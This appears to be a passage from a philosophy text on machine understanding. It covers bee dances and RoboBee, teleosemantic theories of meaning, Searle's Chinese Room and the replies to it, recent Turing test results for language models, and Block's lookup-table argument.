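Landgraf, Bierbach and colleagues (2018), in *Dancing Honey bee Robot Elicits Dance-Following and Recruits Foragers*, criticised this study for using scented test sites and for neither filming the followers nor tracking their flights. The first criticism does little to weaken the results on direction, because there were scented baits on all sides. The other two are fair, and Landgraf and colleagues both filmed the followers and tracked their flights when they tested their own robot, RoboBee, a sponge in plastic foil on the end of a rod. They trained bees to visit two feeders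 200 metres from the hive, then removed the feeders before the robot danced.

Bees followed RoboBee 80 times, on eight of thirteen days, and stayed for an average of 7.2 wagging runs, compared with 5.5 for live dancers. Only six followers had number tags, and the team tracked four of those over eight flights. One had never visited the feeder site RoboBee indicated. After following 31 runs, she flew there first and then went on to the site she knew. A second bee followed 47 runs for a place where there had never been a feeder, set off in a direction between it and a site she knew, and ended up at the familiar one. A third already knew both sites, and after following the robot she twice flew to the one it indicated. The fourth showed little interest in the robot and kept returning to her usual site.

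The evidence that a robot's dance informed a bee about a place she didn't know consists of one clear flight and one ambiguous one. Landgraf and colleagues call their numbers anecdotal, but Michelsen's larger counts and the radar work on live dancers make it likely that the effect is real.

### What the robot lacks

RoboBee has no sensor for flowers, so it can't observe them. It doesn't envisage them either, because a person chose each location and the software turned it into movements. In relation to food, it is like the music player, which decodes what somebody else recorded.

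Michelsen's computer did, however, calculate the sun's position without detecting the sun, and it used the result to set the angle of the dance. Someone could argue that this machine envisages the sun, encodes its position and uses the result, which would satisfy the middle reading of Berrisford's definition. But this model has the same weakness as the heating timer, because nothing the machine senses could ever correct it. The dance is also about food, and the machine has no model of food that it made itself.

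In Berrisford's terms, the person at the keypad encodes RoboBee's message and the bees decode it. If that person enters the wrong angle, the bees fly to the wrong place and the robot keeps dancing as before. This does not yet explain why the angle is wrong, or why a live bee's dance can be wrong when nobody has chosen its angle.

### Meaning as a matter of function

Teleosemantics is the view that a state means what it has the function of indicating. Ruth Millikan, Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed the best-known versions from the 1980s onwards. In most versions, a thing's function, or what it is for, comes from its history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts kept animals alive by pumping blood, so their function is to pump blood rather than to make a thumping noise.

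The rival idea is that a signal means whatever it reliably occurs with. Von Frisch's work with polarised light, whose pattern across a blue sky depends on the sun's position, shows why this makes error hard to explain. He laid a hive flat in a dark tent with a view of a patch of sky, and the bees danced correctly towards a feeder in the west. When he turned a polarising sheet over the comb, their dances turned by the same angle, although the feeder had not moved. Suppose a dance now pointed north-west. Such dances occur with food in the north-west under an open sky, and with food in the west under a turned sheet. On the rival view, then, the dance means "food in the north-west, or food in the west under a turned sheet", which is true, so the bee has made no mistake. Any error can be turned into a truth in this way, by adding its cause to the meaning. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction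 problem.

Functions avoid the problem because a thing can fail to do what it is for. A diseased heart that no longer pumps still has the function of pumping. The failure can also be common. Millikan pointed out that most sperm never fertilise an egg, although that is what sperm are for. Likewise, a kind of dance can have the function of indicating food in the north-west even if many such dances are wrong, provided that enough earlier ones were right to explain why bees still dance. Berrisford similarly writes that evolution has not required animals to communicate perfectly, only accurately enough and often enough for the receivers to find their messages useful.

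An experiment by Harald Esch and his colleagues, published in *Nature* and reported in *Scientific American*, is a good test of the theory. They trained bees to fly through an eight-metre tunnel to a feeder. Bees judge distance by how much scenery passes their eyes, and in a narrow tunnel a lot passes in a short flight. Their dances therefore indicated that the food was much farther away than it was.

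On the accounts of Millikan, Neander and Dretske, meaning does not depend on an onlooker. Millikan would look at the bees that follow the dance. Their flights benefit the colony in the normal way only if there is food where the dance indicates, so the dance means that food is there, and after the tunnel it is false. Neander looked instead at the mechanism that produces a signal, and argued that a mechanism can respond to one thing as a means of responding to another. The bee registers passing scenery in order to register distance. In the tunnel the bee's eyes measured the scenery correctly but the bee got the distance wrong, so the dance is false on this account too. Dretske gave most weight to learning within a lifetime, in which an internal state comes to control some behaviour because of what it indicates. Young bees indicate direction more steadily with practice, which may be a modest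 example.

RoboBee's dances can be judged by two standards. By the standard set by bees' history, every dance was false, because the fields held no sugar during the tests. The experimenters wanted to see where bees would go, so by their standard a dance succeeded if a follower flew in the indicated direction. Both standards come from outside the robot, so its intentionality is derived. A robot that tried dances at random and kept those that brought bees to a sensor in the field would have a better claim to intentionality of its own, because its own successes would have shaped its dances. The discussion of learning from text considers whether training gives the states of a language model a function in this way.

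### The frog and the swamp

A frog flicks out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. In a pond, these are mostly flies, but in a laboratory, the frog will snap at pellets just as readily. The brain state that triggers the tongue might mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Natural selection doesn't seem to determine which, because the three nearly always occurred together in the ponds where frogs evolved. Fodor concluded that an appeal to selection can't give such a state a definite meaning.

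Defenders of teleosemantics disagree about what the frog's state means. Millikan thinks it means something like "frog food", since only food makes the snap worthwhile, so a frog that snaps at a pellet is in error. Neander thinks it means "small dark moving thing", because that is what the frog's visual system evolved to respond to. On her view, the frog sees the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. It would misrepresent only if, for example, a damaged nerve made it snap at something large and still. Others accept that a frog's states are vague on this point.

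Bee dances have some of the same vagueness. Bees dance for water and resin as well as food, and in a swarm they dance for nest sites, so the dance alone may mean no more than "something worth having". But the dance indicates the same location on every interpretation, so a dance that points north-west when the food is in the west is wrong on all of them. The vagueness is therefore a bigger problem for working out exactly what a bee means than for working out whether she can be wrong.

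The other well-known objection comes from a story in Donald Davidson's "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987). Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body is destroyed, and by chance the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman goes home, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and appears to write philosophy. Davidson denied that the copy recognises anyone, since it has never met them, or that it means anything by its words, since it never learned them. Most versions of teleosemantics lead to the same conclusion because the copy's brain has no history of selection or learning, so its states have no functions.

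Many philosophers find this absurd. Swampman would answer questions, avoid traffic and do everything else Davidson would have done, and the two brains would work the same way. If beliefs explain what Davidson does, it seems arbitrary to say something else explains the same behaviour in the copy.

Millikan and Neander accept the conclusion but deny that it matters much. Their theory is about what representation is in actual animals, and intuitions about Swampman are poor evidence against it, much as a story about a liquid that merely looks like water is no evidence against the chemistry of water. Dretske replied more specifically to the complaint that history plays no causal role in the present. He argued that the brain's current wiring explains why a movement happens now, but only history explains why the brain is wired to produce that movement in that situation. A third response changes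 the theory of functions. If a part's function is whatever it now contributes to keeping its owner alive, Swampman's heart and brain have functions from the first second. But functions then depend on what would help in the creature's present surroundings, and it is harder to say which surroundings count.

Swampman would soon acquire a history. If he burned his hand on a stove and avoided stoves afterwards, learning would begin to give his states functions even on Dretske's view, so the disagreement is mostly about his first hours. It matters more for machines, because engineers can copy a trained system in seconds. But unlike Swampman, a copied file has its structure because the original had it, and on Millikan's account such a copy can inherit a function.

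### Computation without a mind

Even if a bee's dance has a meaning and can be false, the bee may not have a mind. Aguilera Dreyse (2013), in *Mindedness*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, argues that some philosophers credit insects with minds because they see only two ways of explaining behaviour, by physics or by psychology. He proposes computation as a third. On his account, explaining what an insect does requires describing how its nervous system processes information, but beliefs and desires add nothing to the explanation. His main argument is that some artefacts that plainly have no mind meet the conditions that Dretske, Fodor and others propose for having one. He holds that a mind belongs to a whole agent that is subject to norms of rationality, and that having one requires information to be widely accessible, general in use and integrated.

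The argument from artefacts assumes that the artefacts have no minds, so it won't persuade anyone who considers that an open question. His positive criteria are more useful because we can check them. Von Frisch would have expected bees to fail them, since he once wrote that a bee's brain is "not made for thinking". Giurfa (2025) quotes this remark in *The cognitive side of communication in social insects*, then describes evidence that bees are more flexible. Bees that follow a dance sometimes ignore it in favour of their own memory of a good site, and rely more on dances when that memory no longer leads them to food. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* (2019) goes further and suggests that a dancing bee may activate the same memories as in flight, while the follower fits the message into its own knowledge of the landscape.

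If recruits combine dances with memories of the landscape, then a bee's information is integrated to some degree. But all of it is about finding things and getting to them. These experiments provide no evidence that a bee could use what she knows about directions for any other purpose, so she would still fail a demanding standard of generality.

### The six questions

1. The bee observes flowers, the sun and the passing ground. Her recruits arguably envisage as well, since they set out for a place that they have never visited and know only from a dance. RoboBee does neither as regards food.

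2. The bee holds a model that works without its object, because she dances in the dark about a place she has left. The robot holds an angle and a duration for a place that somebody else picked.

3. The bee's memory guides her own next flight as well as her dance. The robot's settings control its movements, but whether there is any food makes no difference to what it does next.

4. The bee can be wrong by a standard that comes from the history of her species and her own learning, if teleosemantics is right. The robot can be wrong only by standards that belong to the bees or to its makers.

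5. Bees cope with unfamiliar country, detours and new food sites. When von Frisch tilted an ordinary comb until it lay flat under the open sky, the dancers stopped using gravity and pointed straight at the food. RoboBee would have gone on measuring its angle from a vertical that no longer meant anything.

6. If understanding needs experience, the bee's case depends on whether bees feel anything, which none of the dance experiments was designed to find out. For the robot, the requirement changes nothing, since it has no knowledge of the food that experience could turn into understanding.

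## The Chinese Room: following rules without understanding

RoboBee sends signals about food that bees can use, but it knows nothing about the food. John Searle argued that every computer running a program is in much the same position, however good its answers are. If he was right, a machine could meet Berrisford's definition of a thinker by running a suitable program and still understand nothing.

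### The man in the room

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle responded to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, people will say he didn't, although the story never mentions it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they contained a "script", a store of general information about what happens in restaurants.

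Searle argued against strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands stories, and that the program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

To test strong AI, Searle imagined doing the computer's job himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching characters by their shapes and handing others back. He doesn't know that the batches are a script, a story and some questions, or that the characters he hands back are answers. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, equally well, but he understands those stories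 and not a word of the Chinese ones. In the Chinese case he has everything the computer has, so Searle concludes that the computer doesn't understand the stories either.

Searle was more cautious about the claim that the program explains human understanding. He admitted that he hadn't shown it to be false, but he saw no reason to believe it, since he could run the program without understanding anything.

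The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes several earlier thought experiments of this kind. Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine the size of a mill and finding only parts that push one another. In 1948, Turing described a "paper machine", a chess program that a person carries out by hand, perhaps without knowing that it plays chess. In a 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 students in a stadium spend four hours passing binary numbers to their neighbours, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. Searle's version has an advantage because the man in it understands one language but not the other, so he knows what understanding is and that he lacks it in the second language.

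### The argument in steps

In 1984, Searle put the argument in a more general form:

1. Programs are purely formal.
2. Minds have contents.
3. Form by itself is neither the same as content nor enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, a program by itself is neither the same as a mind nor enough to produce one.

A program is formal because it specifies what to do with symbols based on their shape, regardless of their meaning. Searle also calls form "syntax" and content "semantics". The Chinese Room is his evidence for premise 3, because the man follows the whole program without understanding what the Chinese symbols mean.

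Searle denied that anything could think solely because it runs the right program, but he did not rule out thinking machines. He thought that brains are machines and that an artificial machine might think if it were sufficiently like a brain.

### The systems reply

Supporters of the systems reply agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but they hold that the whole system does. That system consists of the man, the rules, the stock of characters and the notes he makes as he works. This is an objection to premise 3, because if the whole system understands, the story is not an example of form without content.

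Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the characters, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which character means "hamburger". Searle adds that if processing information were enough for part of a person to understand, the stomach would understand too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

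Searle's answer assumes that a person must understand whatever a part of him understands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland replied that parts of our brains solve tensor equations when we catch a cricket ball, but that doesn't mean every cricketer can solve one. David Cole considered questions that weren't about restaurants, such as "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" If someone outside asked these in Chinese, the answers would not be about Searle or draw on his memories and opinions. Cole concluded that if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to somebody other than Searle. Philosophers call that other being a virtual mind and compare it to a video game character, who may be clever or stupid whatever the console is like.

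Searle's stomach example is less of a problem than he supposed for the view that certain computations are enough for a mind. Chalmers (2012) accepts in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that digestion, like every physical process, carries out some computation. But a desktop computer could carry out the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes a process digestion. Someone who holds the view need not think that the stomach's computations are among those that are enough for a mind.

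Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a person's calculations could produce a disembodied understanding that the person is never aware of. Many people will share that reaction, but a judgement about plausibility does not establish premise 3, which is what Searle needed his story to do. Searle's critics have not proved their side either. Searle complained that their only reason for saying the system understands is that it gives the right answers, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough.

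### The robot reply

The man in the room has never connected a Chinese character with a hamburger. Supporters of the robot reply propose putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. They claim that a program with the right connections could understand. They can still accept all three premises, because the conclusion is only about a program by itself. Searle notes that this concedes his main point, that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding.

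Searle still thinks the robot would understand nothing. Suppose the man sits inside the robot's head. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this. The sensors only give him more symbols to match.

Jerry Fodor replied that a man matching symbols inside a robot's head may connect symbols to things in the wrong way, but that this does not show there is no right way. He admitted that nobody knew what the right way was. Teleosemantics is one attempt to describe it, and on Dretske's version a robot could acquire the right connection by learning. The wider problem of how symbols get connected to things, called symbol grounding, comes up again in the discussion of the octopus on the telegraph cable.

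An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that the man's ignorance is weak evidence about the robot. If the robot went on a rampage through Tokyo while he followed his rules, he would not be guilty, because he wouldn't be the one doing it. If someone asked the robot in Chinese what it could see, it would describe the street, whereas he could describe only the walls of his room. This suggests that asking the man is the wrong way to find out whether the robot sees anything, though it doesn't prove that the robot does.

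### The brain simulator reply

Another objection to premise 3 is based on a program that simulates every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker reading a story. If the order of the firings gives the speaker's thoughts their content, then a formal copy of that order should have content too.

Searle found it odd that supporters of strong AI would propose simulating the brain, since he had thought their whole idea was that one can understand the mind without knowing how the brain works. He then replaced the papers in the room with water pipes. Each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, the man follows the program to open and shut valves, and the answers come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation copies the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

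The argument now depends on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it no longer depends on what the man knows, because he only works the valves. In 1990, Paul and Patricia Churchland gave a reason to distrust such intuitions. They imagined someone who waves a magnet about in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that Maxwell was wrong to think that light consists of electromagnetic waves. But a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to make visible waves. The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese, because they thought it used the wrong kind of computation, but they didn't think this showed anything about a system organised like a brain.

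Zenon Pylyshyn's objection is harder to answer. Suppose surgeons replace your brain cells one by one with chips that respond to their neighbours exactly as the cells did. You would go on talking as you do now, but if Searle is right, at some point you would stop meaning anything by it. In a variant, Searle controls the artificial neurons by radio from his room, and neither he nor the patient knows it. The patient's friends notice nothing, and it is hard to see how the patient could either, since anything he reported would show up in his behaviour. Searle can insist that the meaning fades, because small changes can add up to a large one, but he would need to explain what the cells contributed besides their effects on one another.

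### The other minds reply

We judge whether other people understand us by what they say and do, so it seems unfair to treat a computer differently if it passes the same tests. This objection concerns premise 2, that minds have contents. If behaviour is our only evidence that other people's minds have contents, it should count as evidence for machines too.

Searle answers that he is asking what he attributes to other people when he says they understand, not how he knows that they do. He argues that understanding can't be just computation with the right output, because such computation can occur without understanding. He accepts that anyone would credit a robot with a mind if it behaved exactly like a person, but thinks they should stop once they learned that a formal program explained its behaviour.

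Searle is right that evidence of understanding is not the same as understanding, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an evolutionary problem with his answer. If a creature without understanding could behave exactly like one with it, predators and mates would treat the two alike, and natural selection could not have favoured the one that understands. Searle could reply that understanding is how human brains happen to produce intelligent behaviour, even if there are other ways, much as birds and balloons stay in the air by different means. He would then need a way to tell which method a stranger is using. If a visitor from another planet spoke fluent English, we would have to examine its brain to decide whether it understood us, and nobody knows what to look for.

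In 2001, Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room thought experiment because a program that could converse like a native speaker was science fiction. Chatbots can now do this, so his objection no longer holds.

### Whether a running program is purely formal

Chalmers objects to premise 1. A program printed on paper is purely formal and does nothing, but a computer running it is a physical system in which some states cause others. Elsewhere, he parodies Searle's argument with a recipe. Recipes are formal, cakes are crumbly, and form is not enough for crumbliness, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. This argument wrongly assumes that what is true of the recipe is also true of following it.

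The parody is weaker than it first appears, because a recipe specifies flour and butter, whereas a program specifies no materials. Searle would say that this is his point. The same program can run on silicon, on water pipes or on a man with a pencil, so he thinks it cannot account for anything that depends on the material. Chalmers replies that mental properties depend on how the parts of a system affect one another, not on what they are made of. He needs a separate argument for this, and he relies on gradual replacement of the kind Pylyshyn described.

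Searle had earlier argued that a program's symbols have no meaning of their own. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he went further, arguing that there are no symbols without an observer and that nothing is a computer in its own right. On his account, a computer is anything whose states somebody can treat as 0s and 1s, and one can treat the states of anything that way. He claimed that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure.

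Chalmers answers the example of the wall by defining what it takes to run a program. Each rule of a simple machine can be written as (S, I) → (S′, O′), which means that in state S, on input I, the machine goes into state S′ and produces output O′. A physical system runs the program if its states, inputs and outputs can be matched to those in the rules so that every rule corresponds to a reliable cause and effect. The thermostat that turns the heating on at 20 degrees and off at 22 satisfies this condition because, even if the room stays warm all afternoon, the heating would have come on if the room had got cold.

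Someone could also watch a wall for an afternoon and afterwards label each arrangement of its molecules "on" or "off" to match the thermostat's record. But nothing would make the wall go into an "on" arrangement if the room got cold. Complicated programs are even harder to match. Chalmers describes a machine with 1,000 parts, each of which can be in ten conditions. The machine has 10^1000 possible states and at least one rule for each. He puts the chance that an arbitrary set of states would obey every rule at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000).

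Searle expected an answer of this kind. He allowed that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, but he thought the real difficulty would remain, because being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. He argued that a carburettor can be made only of materials, such as brass or steel, that can produce a particular physical effect, whereas a computer can be made of anything whose states someone can treat as symbols. Georges Rey replied that a property may be missing from physics without depending on an observer. Being a predator isn't a physical property like mass either, but foxes would hunt rabbits even if nobody had ever watched them.

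Chalmers has the stronger argument here. It requires only that the voltages in a computer cause one another in the pattern the program describes, which they do whether or not anyone is looking. The voltages don't have to be symbols in their own right. A running program is therefore more than form, but this doesn't settle whether its causal pattern is enough for content. In *The causal topography of cognition*, Harnad (2012) argues against Chalmers that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition without having it.

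### A room with a model in it

Berrisford's definition might seem to avoid Searle's argument. The man decodes English instructions, but neither he nor the room observes a hamburger, and nobody says that either makes a model of one. When Searle retold the story in 1999, he mentioned only boxes of symbols and a book of instructions. That book might contain only a ready-made reply to every possible conversation, like Ned Block's lookup table, discussed in the next case. Berrisford's definition would exclude such a room because it requires a thinker to create and use models.

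But Schank's actual programs contained more than this. In 1978 he claimed that one of them, SAM, could create "a linked causal chain" representing what took place in each story, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His team had supplied the script, but SAM built the chain for each new story itself. In Berrisford's terms, it arguably envisaged some events in a restaurant, encoded them and used the result to answer questions. That is enough to meet the middle reading of the definition. If the man in the room carries out this program, the room contains a model.

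Searle can easily adapt his story to include a model of the world. The man in the room records the story's chain of events on slips of paper, in a code he can't read. He adds slips as the story goes on and consults them to answer questions, without knowing that any of them is about a hamburger. If his ignorance was a good reason to deny that the original room understands, it is also a good reason to deny that this one does.

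The model does, however, let supporters of the systems reply point to more than correct answers. They can replace the slip that records the state of the hamburger with one for a well-cooked hamburger, and predict that the room will now answer that the customer ate his dinner. The ignorance of the man in the room does not matter here, because nobody claims that the model is his. Searle would say that the slip stands for a hamburger only because the programmers interpret it that way. This may be true, but the objection concerns original intentionality and would apply equally to a room with no man in it. So the definition does not escape Searle's argument, but applying it shows that the argument depends less on the man than it seems to.

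Berrisford's practical test of understanding is whether one knows when and how to use a message. The man passes in a very thin sense, since he knows which characters to hand back. But suppose someone sends in a note in Chinese saying that the building is on fire. The man hands out an appropriately alarmed reply but doesn't leave. If he is inside a robot that behaves as a Chinese speaker would, the same rules make him send out characters that move the robot's legs, and it carries him to safety. By Berrisford's test, the robot has understood the note, although the man has not.

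### Making biology or experience a condition

Philosophers call Searle's view biological naturalism. He held that intentionality is a biological phenomenon that probably depends on the chemistry of the brain, as photosynthesis depends on the chemistry of leaves. He saw no more reason to expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand than to expect a simulated rainstorm to make anyone wet. He left open whether Martians might have minds made of other materials. When critics suggested that engineers might one day build devices with whatever causal powers a mind requires, he did not object, but he pointed out that this gave up the claim that a program is enough. He never specified what these powers are. Margaret Boden replied that, as far as anyone understands how the brain supports the mind, the information its chemistry carries is what matters, not the chemistry itself.

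Supporters of phenomenal intentionality say that a program leaves out conscious experience, which they hold is the source of original intentionality. Terence Horgan and John Tienson defended this view in "The Intentionality of Phenomenology and the Phenomenology of Intentionality" (2002), partly by considering what it is like to understand a sentence. "Visiting relatives can be boring" may be a complaint about relatives who visit or about going to visit them. The sentence sounds the same either way, but the experience of hearing it differs with the meaning. Horgan later wrote that this was the real moral of the Chinese Room. The man has no experience of understanding the characters, so if nothing else in the room has one, nothing there is about hamburgers in its own right.

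The obvious difficulty is that people have beliefs while they are asleep. Uriah Kriegel answers in *The Sources of Intentionality* (2011) that unconscious states are about things only in a derived sense, which depends on how an ideal interpreter would read them. This would also stop the regress in Berrisford's account of meaning, but at experience instead of action.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts against the theory. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer "12", but when you heard the question you had the experience of understanding a question about 10 and 14. If that could happen, it seems more natural to say that you understood the question and had a strange experience than that you misunderstood it and answered correctly by luck. A supporter of the theory can deny that such a case is possible, or say it shows only that experience is not enough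 for understanding. Dennett thought Searle had confused meaning something with being conscious of meaning it.

Anil Seth, the neuroscientist whose account of perception Berrisford borrows, makes the most developed recent case that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. Alex O'Connor's interview with Seth, *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, mentions one reason for doubting that the brain's program can be separated from its biology. Some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism as well. Seth's paper concludes that conscious machines are unlikely on current trajectories but become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

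Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, takes the position seriously but objects that most of the properties Seth considers might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive. Also, Seth's argument is about consciousness, so it supports Searle's conclusion only if understanding requires consciousness. Searle's original story doesn't show that it does, though he linked understanding and consciousness more closely in his later work.

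Functionalists believe that something is a belief or a pain because of its causal role, just as anything that holds a door open is a doorstop. They accept that a simulated storm is not wet, but a commenter in the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* points out that a simulated calculator really does add. For functionalists, understanding is like addition, so a good enough simulation of understanding is understanding. Searle would reject the example because he held that a computer that prints "4" doesn't know that "4" means four, so people do the adding and the machine only helps.

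Functionalists do not have to say that the Chinese Room understands Chinese. Rey, a functionalist, pointed out that a room that only exchanges notes does not have the same causal organisation as a Chinese speaker who sees, moves and acts. Similarly, the story of the replaced neurons supports functionalism only for a system that copies the brain's organisation in great detail, so it gives little reason to think that a program understands the questions it answers about restaurants.

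### The six questions

1. The man observes the shapes of the characters but nothing that they are about. A room that runs a program like Schank's arguably envisages, because it fills in events that the story leaves out. The robot observes the street through its camera.

2. Searle's description leaves open whether the room holds a model. A book of ready-made replies would contain none, whereas SAM's causal chain is a small model of a story.

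3. If there is a causal chain, the room uses it, since changing the chain would change the answers. The man uses only the English rules.

4. The room's answers are wrong only by the standards of the people who read them. If it says that the man ate his burned hamburger, nothing goes badly for the room. A robot that had learned from its own mistakes would have a better claim to a standard of its own, though Searle would still deny that its states meant anything to it.

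5. Searle simply stipulates that the room converses as well as a native speaker, so it must cope with new questions. Schank's real programs could answer only a few questions about simple stories. Even the perfect conversationalist does nothing about a fire unless someone connects it to a body.

6. The answer to this question matters more here than in the earlier cases. If understanding requires experience, the man's experience is no help, because it isn't an experience of understanding Chinese, and the room would need a second conscious mind. If it doesn't, the fact that the man feels no understanding is not a reason to deny that the room has any.

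## The lookup table and the formula: the same answers from different mechanisms

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by their answers in conversation, and some language models have now passed his test. Ned Block objected that the test ignores how a machine arrives at its answers. His objection is easier to examine in simpler systems, such as a lookup table for falling objects or a small neural network that learned to add.

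### Turing's test and its recent results

Turing thought the question of whether machines can think was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and then says which is the person. He predicted that by about 2000, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes of questions.

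Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran this version of the game and released their first results in 2025. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. The participants were 126 students and 158 people from an online survey platform, some acting as judges and others as the hidden humans. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then decided which was the human. The researchers told some of the language models to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. With this persona, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without it, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Judges took ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time.

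Jones and Bergen say that a machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell it from a person. Both models passed with the persona and failed without it. Turing's forecast was less demanding, since it required only that judges be right no more than 70% of the time. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without a persona, when judges were right 64% of the time.

Critics have asked for harder tests. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) recommends longer conversations, a quiz for participants beforehand and bonus payments. Jones and Bergen later repeated their experiment with 205 new participants and fifteen-minute conversations. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and ELIZA 17% of the time, so the extra time helped them identify ELIZA but not the language models. Speech has been harder to imitate than text. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real speakers to be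 human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese, but judged no system to be human more than 38% of the time. Newer models have since replaced many of those systems.

Passing the Turing test shows less about understanding than Turing might have hoped. Most judges made small talk, and they took spelling mistakes and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human, so a machine could fail by knowing too much. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

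A pass may also reflect the limits of the judge. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) gave more than 3,800 people pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. When the model was GPT-5, people did only a little better than chance at picking out the human answer, and somewhat better at picking out the machine's. GPT-5 did much better than people at both tasks. A simple statistical model that used features such as typing errors and punctuation was right 92.5% of the time, so the text contained differences that people mostly missed.

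### A machine that only looks up its replies

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) defends the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. Two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances, so that no judge could tell them apart, yet only one might be intelligent.

Block's example is a machine that holds conversations of limited length. Its programmers write down in advance every sensible conversation of that length. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block thought the only intelligence here was the programmers'. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the same possibility in 1956.

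The table would be enormous. If the language has 10,000 words and a conversation is 100 words long, the number of possible strings is

10,000^100 = (10^4)^100 = 10^400.

The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Most of these strings are nonsense, and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so the table could be shorter. Suppose the judge types 50 of the 100 words and has just ten sensible choices for each, and the machine has a stock reply for everything else. The table must still cover 10^50 conversations, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

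Block answered critics who say that a machine nobody could build proves nothing by arguing that it only has to be logically possible. In a later essay, excerpted in edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he describes Turing's proposal as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, and a definition has to fit every case we can coherently describe. If someone defined a bachelor as a man who lives alone, an imaginary bachelor with a flatmate would refute the definition.

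This is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence as the ability to converse, but a weaker one to someone who treats conversation as evidence of intelligence. Stuart Shieber argued in 2007 that the size of the table supports using the Turing test. If a conversation is long enough and the judge can say anything, a machine that looked up complete replies would have to be too large to exist, so any real machine that passed would have to work some other way. Its method might still be unimpressive, such as joining stored fragments by crude rules, and five minutes of small talk would not rule this out.

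Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes Block's argument even as an objection to a definition. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence. One could add in his support that a table written last year has no sensible reply to a question about this morning's news, but differences of this kind do not seem enough to defeat Block's example. A person who has spent the year in a sealed room has no sensible reply either, and nobody would call that person unintelligent for it. The programmers could also write the table to imitate such a person.

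### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

Chen and colleagues reduce the problem to two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a list of observed falls and gives the right answer to 83% of the questions on a test. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²,

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. It gets only 76% right because it ignores air resistance, whereas LOOK-UP's observations include the effect of air.

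Invented figures show how this can happen for a ball that cannot fall faster than 40 metres per second through air. LOOK-UP has entries for one, two and three seconds.

| Time | True fall in air | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 s | 18.9 m | 18.9 m | 19.6 m |
| 2.5 s | 28.9 m | no entry | 30.6 m |
| 3 s | 40.6 m | 40.6 m | 44.1 m |

Chen and colleagues imagine two scientists who agree on all the facts about the systems. Dr Benchmark, who holds a simple ability-based account, ranks LOOK-UP higher because of its score. Dr Decode, who holds a model-based account, ranks EQUATION higher because it contains the relation between time and distance, which LOOK-UP's list leaves implicit.

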